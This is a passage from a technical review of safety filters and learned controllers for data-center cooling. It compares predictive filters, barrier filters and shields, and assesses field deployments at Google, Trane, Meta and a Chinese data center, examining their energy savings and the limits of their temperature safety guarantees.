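| None | 78.67 | 85.31 | 23.31 | 97.33 |
| Predictive, linear model | 0 | No solution | 68.08 | No solution |
| Neural network | 7.37 | 9.56 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Learned optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictive filter almost tripled the violations in one of the four cases. However, it also failed on a simple mass moving along a line, even though it had the exact model. The noise in that test affected only the proposals, and the feasibility argument shows that no proposal can leave a predictive filter without a plan. The baseline therefore probably started outside its safe region or lacked an invariant terminal set, so these results are weak evidence against a properly built predictive filter.

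Yin and colleagues also simulated a process of four connected water tanks, which is closer to industrial equipment. Without a filter, the noisy controller violated a constraint in up to 49 percent of steps. Each of the three filters prevented every violation. The predictive filter, which had a good linear model of the tanks, usually changed the inputs least. At the highest noise level, its total squared change was 9.3, compared with 25.3 for the learned optimization. But the learned optimization needed less than 1 percent as much computation.

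The learned filter is trained by reinforcement learning and learns its constraints from a penalty for each violation. It therefore has to violate limits to learn them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an operating data center. Yin and colleagues derive a test that can prove the trained filter safe for every action the controller proposes, but the test assumes no disturbance and requires a model of the plant (the matrices *A* and *B*), which training does not.

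The filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues built for neural-network ensembles keeps its backup plan inside their certain set, where the networks largely agree. For a single state variable, the measure of certainty is

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance).

If the networks predict a noise variance of 0.04 and the variance between their predictions is 0.01, the certainty is 0.8. The filter compares this certainty with a threshold that the engineer sets. The filter starts from a region where a known controller is safe and expands its terminal set as new data arrive.

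The researchers' learning experiments used the simplified calculation, which has no formal guarantee. Policies with this filter performed about as well as those without one. The filter sometimes found no feasible plan, and the researchers then relied on softened constraints and on Wabersich and Zeilinger's stored plan. They name slow optimization as a main limitation and leave hardware tests to future work.

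### Policies that lean on the filter

With some policies, the filter ends up choosing every command. Suppose the load in the example hall is a steady 0.5 °C per minute, and the policy always proposes the lowest command that the ramp limit allows. With the predictive filter, the hall gradually warms to 26.4 °C and the command settles at 0.5. From then on the filter chooses every command, and a jump to the worst load would take the air to exactly 27.0 °C. This is safe if the filter's worst-case load is right, but it leaves no margin if that load is too low.

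A barrier filter with *s* = 0.2 would hold the hall at 25.2 °C under the same load and policy. The hall would be cooler than the optimizer would set it, but the operator would have 1.2 °C in reserve.

With the shield, the same policy makes the command oscillate. At 26.2 °C and a last command of 0.5, the shield rejects 0.4 and applies 0.6. The air cools a little, so the shield accepts the policy's next reduction, until another reduction is unsafe and the backup controller overrides it. The command keeps moving between 0.4 and 0.6, which would wear out a real valve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found such "chattering" when a policy took no account of its filter. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction avoids chattering in this example, though not in every plant.

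Filtered policies can also get stuck. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car with four possible parking spaces. When a wall blocked the policy's preferred route, the car reached a space in none of 50 runs using a filter that corrected only that route, with a planning horizon of two seconds. It stopped safely near the wall and stayed there. Without the wall, the same filter succeeded in all 50 runs. A filter that considered all four routes together succeeded in 99 of the 100 runs and had no collisions.

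A cooling plant could get stuck in a similar way. If a policy keeps proposing to switch off one chiller before starting a more efficient one, the filter will reject the first step every time and the old chiller will keep running. An engineer should therefore record how often the filter intervenes and whether the same proposal recurs.

Jun and Joa also bound the performance that filtering can cost:

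*J*(filtered) ≥ *J*(original) − √2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)².

*J* is the expected discounted reward and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest gain or loss from changing a single input, and δ limits how much the filtered policy's probabilities can differ from the original's. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε√δ is about 14,000, so the bound is of little practical use unless the filter hardly changes the policy.

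### Training with the filter

An engineer can add the filter to a finished policy or include it during training. A policy trained without the filter has learned from trajectories that the filter may not allow. For example, it might have learned to let the hall reach 26.9 °C at a low command and then cool it quickly. Once the filter prevents this, the rest of the policy's strategy may work badly.

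Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfect filter can reach the performance of the best safe policy. A perfect filter passes every input after which the plant can still remain safe forever, and changes all others. They treat the filter as part of the plant, so the policy receives the reward for the input the filter applied, and only safe inputs affect what it learns. Since the filter passes every safe input, it never blocks the best safe policy. The result requires that the plant start in a safe state and that the learning algorithm converge when used without a filter. In their tests on simulated robots, no violations occurred during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of policies without a filter.

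The filter in the example hall is perfect if the load can reach 0.8 °C per minute at any time. If the true maximum is 0.6, the filter blocks some safe inputs, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss of performance. Filters for real plants usually have this problem, because error bounds and simplified safe sets are cautious by design. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and operating with the most permissive filter available. For a cooling plant, better data on the worst-case load could save energy even if the policy stays the same.

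Training with a filter can also produce a policy that is unsafe without it. Because the filter corrects unsafe proposals and the policy receives no penalty for them, training does not discourage them. The policy could propose zero cooling at every step and still receive the full reward. After a year without violations, an operator might conclude that the policy is safe enough to run alone, even though the record covers only the policy and filter together. A small penalty for each intervention would discourage unsafe proposals, but too large a penalty would make the policy overcautious.

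### Filters for buildings and power grids

Building researchers have started to use filters, sometimes to limit energy use rather than temperature. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri et al., 2026) simulates heating in an apartment of the Swiss research building NEST, using a model fitted to measured data. The grid operator can ask the apartment to keep its energy use within a budget for a given period. The filter then limits how far the heating valve opens, based on the energy left in the budget divided by the time left, with some tolerance that depends on the room temperature and the electricity price.

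The filtered controller reportedly complied fully with the grid operator's requests and achieved savings of up to 50 percent compared with a rule-based controller. Comfort violations were slightly higher than with the same learning method without a filter. The filter needs no thermal model, because the controller can count and limit energy use directly. It does not guarantee room temperature, which also depends on the weather and the building. A server hall would need the opposite priority, with a hard limit on temperature and a flexible energy budget.

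For data centers, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing an unsafe action with the nearest one in an admissible set, and testing candidate policies in a simulated copy of the facility before using them. The protection depends on how engineers define that set. If the set contained every command that keeps the example hall within 27 °C for the next minute, it would allow a command of 0.4 at 26.2 °C. The air would reach only 26.6 °C in that minute, but from there no permitted ramp could guarantee staying within the limit.

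A learned correction can also fail to remove every violation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites a power-grid method that moves infeasible settings to the nearest feasible ones. The method still left voltage violations of up to about 1 percent of the nominal value. These were within the accepted band of 5 percent, but the review concludes that such a correction layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

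Verifying the policy itself would make an online filter unnecessary. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained a neural-network policy in a building simulator. They used limits on how steeply its outputs can change to show that the temperatures stay in an invariant set, with a margin of 2.003 °C. This approach adds no computation during operation and cannot cause chattering. But the certificate applies only to that policy, so the engineer has to repeat the analysis after every retraining, while a filter's guarantee would remain valid.

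## Cooling controllers that learn on the running plant

In three projects, Google and its partners let learned controllers run real cooling equipment and keep learning from it. Such cases are rare, and Ullah and colleagues find that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. All three checked inputs against fixed limits before applying them. None offered a worst-case guarantee for temperature, although each had measures that made overheating less likely.

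### Google's server floor

Lazic and colleagues began with a model that predicted no change, whatever the fans and valves did. To replace it with a useful one, their controller spent three hours moving every fan and valve at random. Every 30 seconds, each input took a step

*u*ₖ₊₁ = max( *u*_min, min( *u*_max, *u*ₖ + *v*ₖ ) ),

where *v*ₖ was equally likely to have any value between −Δ and Δ. The engineers took the range from *u*_min to *u*_max from past records, and Δ limited how far an input could move in one step.

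Inputs that each stay within a safe range may still be unsafe in combination. Suppose two air handlers cool the example hall, each by up to 0.5 °C per minute. In the records, each sometimes ran as low as 0.2 while the other ran at 0.5, so the total never fell below 0.7. A random walk within the recorded ranges could put both at 0.2, and under the worst load of 0.8 the hall would then warm by 0.4 °C per minute. If dozens of handlers move independently, they are very unlikely to all be low at once, but a few neighbors could easily be. A peer reviewer asked Lazic and colleagues whether they also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The safeguards they describe for this phase all apply to inputs.

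The exploration produced a better model than the week of ordinary records. The researchers also trained a model on three hours of data from a *certainty-equivalent* controller, which applies the input that would be best if its current model were exactly right. The figures below combine fan power and water use, in arbitrary units, for readings close to their targets while each model was used to control the floor.

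| Training data | Average cost | Share of readings close to target |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| One week of ordinary records | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| Three hours of certainty-equivalent control | 140.4 | 87.9% |

Control with the model learned from certainty-equivalent data cost 27 percent more than control with the model learned from random exploration. A certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck with a wrong model. If early data wrongly suggest that a fan has little effect, the controller leaves that fan at its minimum and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The incoming water was warmer during the test of the certainty-equivalent model, which makes cooling harder, and the same reviewer asked about that difference. But the researchers also compared costs within four ranges of water temperature and server load, and this model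 cost 18 to 31 percent more in all four.

### Temperature as a target

In operation, the controller on the server floor minimizes

Σ *q*(*x* − *x*_sp)² + Σ *r*(*u* − *u*_min)²

over all planned steps. Here *x* is a temperature or pressure, *x*_sp its setpoint, *u* a fan speed or valve opening, and *q* and *r* are weights. The limits on inputs are hard. The software writes each planned input as the previous one plus Δ tanh(*z*), clips the result to the permitted range, and optimizes *z*. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, no value of *z* can break an input limit, even if the model is wrong or the optimizer stops early. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only the inputs.

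Temperature appears only in the cost function. A reading half a degree above the setpoint is penalized as much as a reading half a degree below it, and the optimizer allows a higher temperature whenever that saves enough fan power and water. The air can therefore stay slightly above its setpoint all the time, as it can with a purely quadratic penalty on violations.

The operator therefore has to put the setpoint far enough below the real limit, and the method does not determine how far. The controller also regulates the median of each local group of sensors. This protects it from a single failed sensor but can hide a hot spot. For example, three sensors that read 24, 25 and 31 °C have a median of 25 °C.

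The paper shows only that temperatures looked safe while the researchers were observing them, which is the weakest of the usual safety claims. Temperatures stayed close to their setpoints most of the time, but the tests lasted about a day each, with server load between roughly 65 and 85 percent of its maximum and incoming water at about 20 to 21 °C. Lazic and colleagues note that long-term operation may need further exploration to account for rare conditions and drift, which they did not study. They keep updating the model during operation, but only with readings it predicted badly, so that uneventful data do not swamp the rest. A faulty sensor would also produce such readings, and the model would then learn from the fault.

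The main obstacle to using robust MPC on this floor would have been setting the error bound, because three hours of data collected within a safe range provide little information about how the floor behaves at full load.

The researchers also compared their controller with the PID loops at the same setpoints. The average quadratic cost was 116.7 with their controller and 142.2 with the PID loops, although the loops had the lower cost when the water was cool and the load low. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) cites this result as a 17.9 percent cost reduction, which matches these averages but doesn't measure the saving on electricity and water bills. In dollars the saving was 6 percent, rising to about 9 percent when the controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. Lazic and colleagues attribute the potential 9 percent partly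 to operating at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, so some of the saving probably came from running with a smaller safety margin.

### Google's chiller plants

Google's better-known project concerned the plants that supply the chilled water. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind that recommended settings to the operators. One group of neural networks predicted the average future PUE. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the plant within its operating limits.

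The headline figure was a reduction of up to 40 percent in cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate this to a 15 percent reduction in "PUE overhead", the part of the PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the overhead would fall from 0.12 to about 0.10. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports this as a 15 percent improvement in overall PUE, which would give the same site a PUE of 0.95. That is impossible because a facility cannot use less energy than the computing equipment inside it.

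Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system set the inputs itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how this worked. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted the effect of possible inputs on future energy use. The software then chose the inputs that promised the lowest energy use within the safety constraints and sent them to the data center, where the local control system checked them again. The post lists eight safety mechanisms:

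| Mechanism | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which discards inputs with low confidence | Before the plant receives an input |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and by the local control system | Before the plant receives an input |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Continuously |
| Monitoring for violated constraints | Continuously |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | After a violation |
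| Smooth transfer, which prevents sudden changes | During a failover |
| The old rules as a backup | After the learned controller hands over |
| Human override | Whenever an operator chooses |

Two-layer verification can guarantee that inputs stay within their limits, because the local system can reject any setting outside its permitted range. Whether it also keeps the temperature within limits depends on what the local system checks, which Gamble and Gao do not specify. The confidence estimate comes from the networks themselves, so it can be high even when their predictions are wrong.

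Automatic failover limits the damage from a violation that has already happened. Suppose the example hall has just reached 27.0 °C with a command of 0.3, and the load jumps to 0.8. Even if the backup immediately starts the fastest possible ramp, the air will reach 28.0 °C. To prevent the violation, the system would have to hand over to the backup at 26.0 °C, and finding that threshold requires a worst-case prediction.

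Google also restricted the learned controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. This could be the most valuable safeguard if someone had shown that every input in the range is safe in the worst case. A fixed range works poorly in the example hall. It guarantees that the limit holds only if the lowest permitted command is 0.8, and then the air keeps getting colder whenever the load is lower. A real plant usually settles at some temperature for each setting, so a fixed range can work better there. But Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, and a proof for the old range would not cover the wider one.

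They report that the system was operating safely in several data centers but don't give the number of violations or failovers. The public evidence on temperature is therefore weaker than for the server floor, where Lazic and colleagues at least plotted how far readings were from their setpoints.

### What the Google figures show

Over nine months of direct control, the reported improvement grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao attribute this to learning, because the training data grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million in the same period. The season may also have contributed. Their graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018 and plots an average over the preceding twelve months of operation under the learned controller. If direct control began shortly before the graph does, the early values come mostly from warm weather, and the later ones include a winter.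 One of Google's operators praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water. The baseline was the plant's historical performance, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how Google adjusted it for weather or changes in equipment.

Jadhav and Liu write that the 40 percent figure drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They cite Lazic and colleagues, whose paper contains no such criticism. The objection is still fair. Evans and Gao published their result in a company blog post with a graph of one typical day of testing, and promised to explain the method in an upcoming publication. Readers outside Google cannot check from the post how many days the test lasted or how closely the plant kept to its limits. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings may be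 a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own facilities.

People also disagree about whether Google used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the system as reinforcement learning, and so does Phaidra, a company whose founders helped build it, in *Built on operational expertise*. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that the controller was not predictive control. Google's posts of 2016 and 2018 never use the term "reinforcement learning".

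The disagreement is about what the networks predicted. In predictive control, they predict the effects of a whole sequence of inputs that the optimizer chooses. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Luo and colleagues used, they predict what follows a single input if the existing policy chooses the later ones. The controller applies the input with the best prediction, collects new data and retrains, so the policy gradually improves. Gamble and Gao's description fits both methods. Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, call their algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centers, which makes the reinforcement learning label plausible. The label matters little for safety, because in either case the temperature predictions came from neural networks without a published error bound.

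The system's current use is unclear. Google's 2018 post shows that it had direct control in multiple data centers at that time. Data Centre Magazine says it is deployed across Google's global fleet, but the magazine's mistake about PUE is a reason not to rely on that claim.

### The Trane trials

The method is much easier to examine in the trials that Luo and colleagues ran with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings. The other plant served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller worked as follows:

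1. Once a day, it retrained ten neural networks. For a given state and input, each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained measurements would reach in that time.
2. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 candidate inputs that satisfied all 59 input constraints. Each candidate consisted of 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps in use.
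3. For each candidate and each constrained measurement, it calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. It kept the candidate only if μ + ασ ≤ *h* for every upper limit *h*, with α = 1, and applied the corresponding test to lower limits.
4. In 95 percent of decisions, it chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In the other 5 percent it explored, choosing at random among the remaining candidates but favoring those with low predicted power and high disagreement.
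5. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen input, and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

The test in the third step resembles a safety filter, but Luo and colleagues claim only that it satisfies the constraints if the prediction model is correct, and "correct" has to mean more than accurate on average. The networks learn by minimizing squared error, so with enough data they predict the average peak temperature after an input. Suppose a command of 0.4 in the example hall leads to a peak of 26.5 °C nine times out of ten, and to 27.2 °C the tenth time because the load jumps. Ten well-trained networks would all predict about the average, 26.57 °C, so σ would be close to zero and the filter would accept a command that breaks the limit one time in ten. More data would make the networks agree more closely, but it would not make the load jump less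 often.

The filter therefore does not enforce a chance constraint either. Even if σ were the standard deviation of a normally distributed prediction error, a margin of one σ would leave a 16 percent chance of violation for a candidate right at the threshold.

The trials provide better evidence on energy. Over the three months of alternating days, the learned controller used about 9 percent less energy than the rule list at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule lists beforehand, which made them a stronger baseline. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to make the condenser water colder, which cut the chillers' power use by more than it raised the towers'. Rawat rightly calls the trials two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

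The researchers worked hard to make the networks respond to the inputs. They checked a few dozen known relationships, for instance by changing a chiller's setpoint by half a degree and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what experts and past data suggested. The combined score on these checks became the main criterion for deploying a new model, ahead of ordinary prediction error. They also discarded the rule list's records, although these held about ten times as much data as the learned controller's. The checks can catch a network that ignores a valve, but they do not limit how wrong its temperature prediction can be on an extreme day.

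### Why the researchers guaranteed only the input constraints

The controller could guarantee the input constraints by discarding every candidate that broke one. Constraints on measurements, however, apply to future readings. In one example from the paper, the highest reading of a temperature sensor over the prediction period must stay at or below 45 °F. That reading depends on weather and cooling demand as well as on the input, and an input can affect the plant for a long time. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee such constraints as hard limits. They also rejected soft constraints, because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people involved. Some small violations were acceptable at these sites, so the researchers relied on predictions and adjusted the system by hand where necessary.

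Robust control can guarantee that a future measurement stays within a limit if someone supplies a disturbance set and an error bound, and if the equipment is powerful enough, so "impossible" is too strong as a general statement. The researchers could hardly have supplied the set or the bound, because they started with no accurate simulator and less than a year of records.

Some limits also changed over time. The limit on one temperature was three degrees above a value that depended on another measurement, up to an overall maximum. If that limit falls, the plant can violate it even while the temperature stays constant. A worst-case guarantee would therefore also have to cover the limit's future values.

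Another problem was that the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, while a constraint to protect the chillers prevented them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Stopping a chiller could therefore look safe for 15 minutes but leave the plant short of cooling for the rest of the two hours. If the example hall lost half its cooling capacity in this way and the load then rose to 0.8, the air would warm by 0.3 °C per minute, from 24 to 27 °C in ten minutes. In robust MPC, the terminal set prevents the controller from making such a decision. Luo and colleagues instead used rules based on expert advice and past data, rather than the networks, to choose the number of chillers.

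### Violations and conflicting constraints

Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the system saved energy "while satisfying system constraints", but their detailed results show that both the learned controller and the rule list violated some of the measurement constraints. The learned controller satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the rule list did. These results support a comparison with the existing controller under the conditions of the trial, but not any of the formal safety claims, because the averages don't show how large the violations were or how long they lasted.

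The energy comparison excludes the two hours after each daily handover so that one controller's effects are not attributed to the other. This is sensible for measuring energy, but a study of worst-case safety would have to include those hours, because changing controllers is a disturbance.

The researchers attribute some of the violations to constraints that were too tight. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance as a set of inequalities. Sometimes the resulting constraints contradicted each other, leaving the controller with no permitted input. At other times they prevented the learned controller from taking actions that it would have chosen and that the rule list did take. In both cases the team worked with Trane to find out which constraints were necessary, and relaxed some of them.

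The plant went back to the rule list when no candidate remained or when the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. In the second case, an operator had to switch the learned controller back on. Going back to the rule list kept the plant running, but it relied on the list being able to handle whatever state the plant was in.

Incorrect constraints would also have been a problem for a formally safe controller. A robust MPC with contradictory limits has no feasible plan, and one with a missing limit can damage equipment while satisfying every constraint in its proof. The constraints changed after the trials had begun, and with a robust controller, each change to a measurement limit would have required rechecking the invariant set. Luo and colleagues found these errors only because they ran the system and regularly compared its decisions with those of the rule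 list. A robust controller for a new plant would probably need a similar trial period before anyone could trust its constraints.

### Sensor drift

The temperature sensors in the Trane trials drifted over time, so two sensors measuring nearly the same water could disagree. In one case, the constraint required the water in the common supply pipe to stay at or below 45 °F according to the sensor there. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so when the chiller's setpoint was 45 °F, the pipe sensor read 43 °F. The controller learned this difference and raised the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F.

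Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that the controller discovered, and it was one if the pipe sensor was right. If the chiller's sensor was right, the water was at 47 °F, and the controller had exceeded the limit by 2 °F while appearing to satisfy the constraint. The two readings alone don't show which sensor is wrong, so someone has to check both sensors against a reliable thermometer.

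Correcting the drift can also cause a violation. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor to match the other one, a setpoint of 47 °F suddenly produces water that both sensors measure as 47 °F. The networks might detect the change from the current readings. Otherwise they have to learn it from new data, and the plant produced only about 300 examples a day. After one day, the new examples would make up 3 percent of a training set of 10,000 (roughly a month of data), and the other 97 percent would still suggest that 47 °F is safe.

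Other sensors got stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or reported in different units from the constraints. A reading stuck at 44 °F satisfies a limit of 45 °F however warm the water gets. Automatic checks caught many of these faults. The team found others only by watching the controller closely, or because the plant had already gone back to the rule list.

A worst-case guarantee would need a limit on how far a sensor can drift between calibrations, and the controller would have to stay that far from the constraint. For a drift of 2 °F (about 1.1 °C), the controller in the example hall would have to keep the thermometer reading at or below 25.9 °C. That margin would be larger than the one the tube requires for forecast and model errors.

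## Cooling controllers trained on records and simulators

Google's server-floor controller learned from three hours of random inputs on a live hall. A controller can avoid such experiments by learning from the plant's records or from a simulator and taking over the equipment only after training, so a bad policy can't overheat a real server during training. The Trane controller trained on stored data, as Rawat notes, but kept adding to those data by exploring on the plant.

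Training away from the plant shifts the danger from training to the first days of operation, when the policy may take the plant into states that the training data did not contain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* that rare and abnormal cases are hard to collect from a data center in stable operation. A simulator can include a heat wave or a chiller failure only if an engineer thinks to add it, and the simulated plant may respond differently from the real one.

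### Learning from a fixed set of records

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on past records alone. Many versions learn a *value function* *Q*(*x*, *u*), an estimate of the total future reward after input *u* in state *x*. For each recorded step, training moves *Q*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) toward

*r*ₖ + γ *Q*(*x*ₖ₊₁, π(*x*ₖ₊₁)).

The last term can introduce errors because the policy π may choose an input that nobody has tried in that state, so the network must extrapolate its value. On a live plant, applying the input would reveal any error in that estimate. Offline training has no new measurements to correct it, so the policy shifts toward inputs whose value the network overestimates.

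Suppose the records of the example hall contain only commands between 0.5 and 0.8. If the network wrongly extrapolates that a command of 0.2 saves energy without warming the air, the policy will output 0.2. Under the worst load of 0.8, the hall would then warm by 0.6 °C per minute.

Zhan and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, had this problem in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. They had 20 months of records for Room A and 15 months for Room B, about 320,000 samples in all. But PID loops had run the cooling units throughout, and operators had rarely changed the setpoints, so fan speeds and valve openings covered only a narrow range.

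### Physics in the model

The researchers tried to get more out of these records by building some structure into the learned model. A graph network links each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. The model compresses the state and the input into vectors *z* and *v*, and two further networks predict how *z* changes. Network *F* predicts the change from the present state to the next state *z*′, and network *G* predicts the change back. Training penalizes any departure from

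*F*(*z*, *v*) = −*G*(*z*′, *v*).

Zhan and colleagues call this condition *time-reversal symmetry*, after the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold when time runs backward. The condition is weaker than the name suggests, because it requires only that the step back undo the step forward. A model of a cooling room can satisfy it, even though heat flow in a room isn't symmetric in time, since hot and cold air mix but never separate by themselves.

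The graph structure and the symmetry condition both reduced prediction errors on Room B's data. Neither bounds the error, because two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. If the example hall warms by 0.3 °C, *F* could predict +0.1 and *G* could predict −0.1, and the condition would hold exactly.

### Keeping the policy near the data

The policy maximizes the average over the records of

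λ*Q*(*x*, π(*x*)) − (π(*x*) − *u*)² − ℓ(*x*, π(*x*)),

where *u* is the recorded input, ℓ measures how much *F* and *G* disagree, and λ sets the weight of the expected reward. The second term keeps the policy close to what the old controller did, and the third discourages inputs for which the two networks disagree.

These terms discourage departures from the recorded commands but set no hard limit on them. If λ*Q* rises by 0.2 for every unit by which the command falls, the second term lets the policy go 0.1 below the recorded command. If it rises by 0.6, the policy goes 0.3 below. Zhan and colleagues tuned this weight and found that a moderate increase could save more energy. Staying near the records also helps only in states that the records contain, which exclude, for example, an afternoon hotter than any in the data.

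The temperature limit enters through the reward. The production rooms had a cold-aisle limit of 25 °C, and each sensor reading *T* adds a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + exp(*T* − 25)).

This penalty is small well below the limit and rises by about one unit per degree above it. Because the reward adds up the penalties from all the sensors, many cool readings can outweigh a hot one. With 21 sensors at exactly 25 °C, the penalties total 14.6. With 20 sensors at 22 °C and one at 35 °C, they total 11.0, so the room with the dangerous hot spot gets a higher reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that such penalties may not ensure safety under some special conditions.

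### Two thousand hours in production

The tests ran between January and December 2024 in rooms that served a large video-sharing website. The table gives the energy used by the cooling units in each room as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

| Cooling units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID) | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 | 6.5 or 7.5 hours |
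| 4 | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 | 6.5 or 7.5 hours |
| 6 | 3.63 | 5.06 | 6 days |
| All (11 in A, 10 in B) | 3.40 | 4.85 | 24 hours in A, 55 in B |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent and no safety or operating limit violations in more than 2,000 hours. The runs with four units are the fairest comparison because they were in the same week as the PID runs. The highest savings come from comparing autumn runs under full control with two days of PID control in May, so some of the difference could be seasonal. In a longer test, the policy controlled four units in Room B for 14 days, and PID controlled them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy per unit of server energy at every load.

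The percentages cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. In Room A, full control reduced their power by about 5 kW, while the servers drew roughly 550 kW. The policy tended to run the fans slower and open the water valves wider, which could shift some of the work to the chiller plant. The researchers checked for this and found no marked change in pump speed or incoming water temperature. This makes a large increase in the plant's power use unlikely, although measurements of the chillers' electricity use would have been more direct evidence.

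Several precautions protected the rooms during the tests. The researchers evaluated candidate policies offline and inspected their outputs before giving any of them control. The operator let the policy control only four units at first, then six, and finally all of them. Until the policy controlled every unit, the PID loops running the others could partly compensate for its mistakes. The 25 °C limit was two degrees below the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, so a small violation would probably have done no harm.

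The software also discarded faulty sensor readings and smoothed the commands. Every five minutes, it applied the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. This prevents one bad output from causing a large jump, but it delays the response to an emergency. Suppose the example hall used this smoothing, and the load jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 while the command was 0.5. If the policy immediately output 0.8, the command would rise to 0.56, then 0.62, 0.68, 0.74 and finally 0.80, with five minutes at each step. The hall would warm by 3.0 °C before the cooling matched the load. Even if the policy immediately output the command for full cooling, the hall would warm by 1.5 °C, compared with 0.3 °C for the fastest ramp the equipment allows.

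Because violations are unacceptable in production rooms, the researchers compared methods in a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They set a stricter limit of 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three loads. Two earlier learning methods used little energy but exceeded the limit, while the new one stayed below it. Making the temperature penalty five or ten times larger hardly changed energy use, which the researchers take as a sign of a robust design. It could also mean that the policy never came close enough to the limit for the penalty to matter, in which case the tests provide little evidence of how it behaves near the limit.

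### Meta's simulator

Meta trained its controller in a simulator. Most of its data centers cool servers with outdoor air. They keep this air between 18 and 30 °C, using water to cool or humidify it when necessary. The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from the weather, the server load and the building's physical properties. Meta started from recorded states, tried different inputs in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward, then trained the policy on these examples.

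The engineers can also simulate conditions that the plant has never experienced. Meta reported in 2024 that this makes the controller more reliable during unusual events. The size of this advantage over using records alone depends on the simulator's accuracy in those conditions, and Guo and Barooah's warning about chiller models outside normal operation is a reason for caution.

Since 2021, the policy has set the airflow in a pilot region. Meta reports that the policy reduced fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average. Because fan power grows with the cube of speed, cutting fan energy by 20 percent requires only about 7 percent less airflow. Meta appears to have calculated the energy saving by comparing the policy's airflow with the airflow the old control system would have set, so the saving is partly an estimate even though the policy controlled real equipment.

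The policy could do only limited damage, because it sets one quantity and the building's control system still regulates temperature and humidity. Too little airflow could still let hot air return to the cold aisle, so the policy is trained to limit the temperature rise there or to keep the pressure there higher than in the hot aisle. Meta writes that conditions never went out of specification, but does not say how many hours this covers. At the time, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers.

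### Checking actions against a digital twin

A *digital twin* is a simulator that adjusts itself to match measurements from the plant. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, the twin simulates the inputs proposed by several policies, starting from the plant's present state, to determine which need correcting. The software selects the proposal with the best result, and a human expert may then approve it, change it or choose a conservative alternative.

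Such corrections can be more reliable when they use physics than when they use a model fitted to records alone. Ullah and colleagues train a policy by imitation and then correct its actions with a physics model. This reduced temperature violations far more than a penalty in the reward did. In an unfamiliar state, however, the correction is only as good as the physics model. Wang and colleagues distinguish models with unknown parameters, such as the exact power curve of a fan, from models with missing terms, such as heat that enters through the walls. Updating parameters from new data can fix the first problem but not the second, so they suggest learning the missing terms from data.

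If the same digital twin is used to train a policy and check its actions, an error in the twin can affect both. Suppose a twin of the example hall is set up so that full command cools the air by 1.0 °C per minute, but a stuck valve limits the real cooling to 0.7 °C per minute. A policy trained in this twin may let the air get warm because the simulated air cools quickly, and its actions will pass a check that uses the same twin. A check based on separate measurements of the cooling capacity would be more likely to catch the error.

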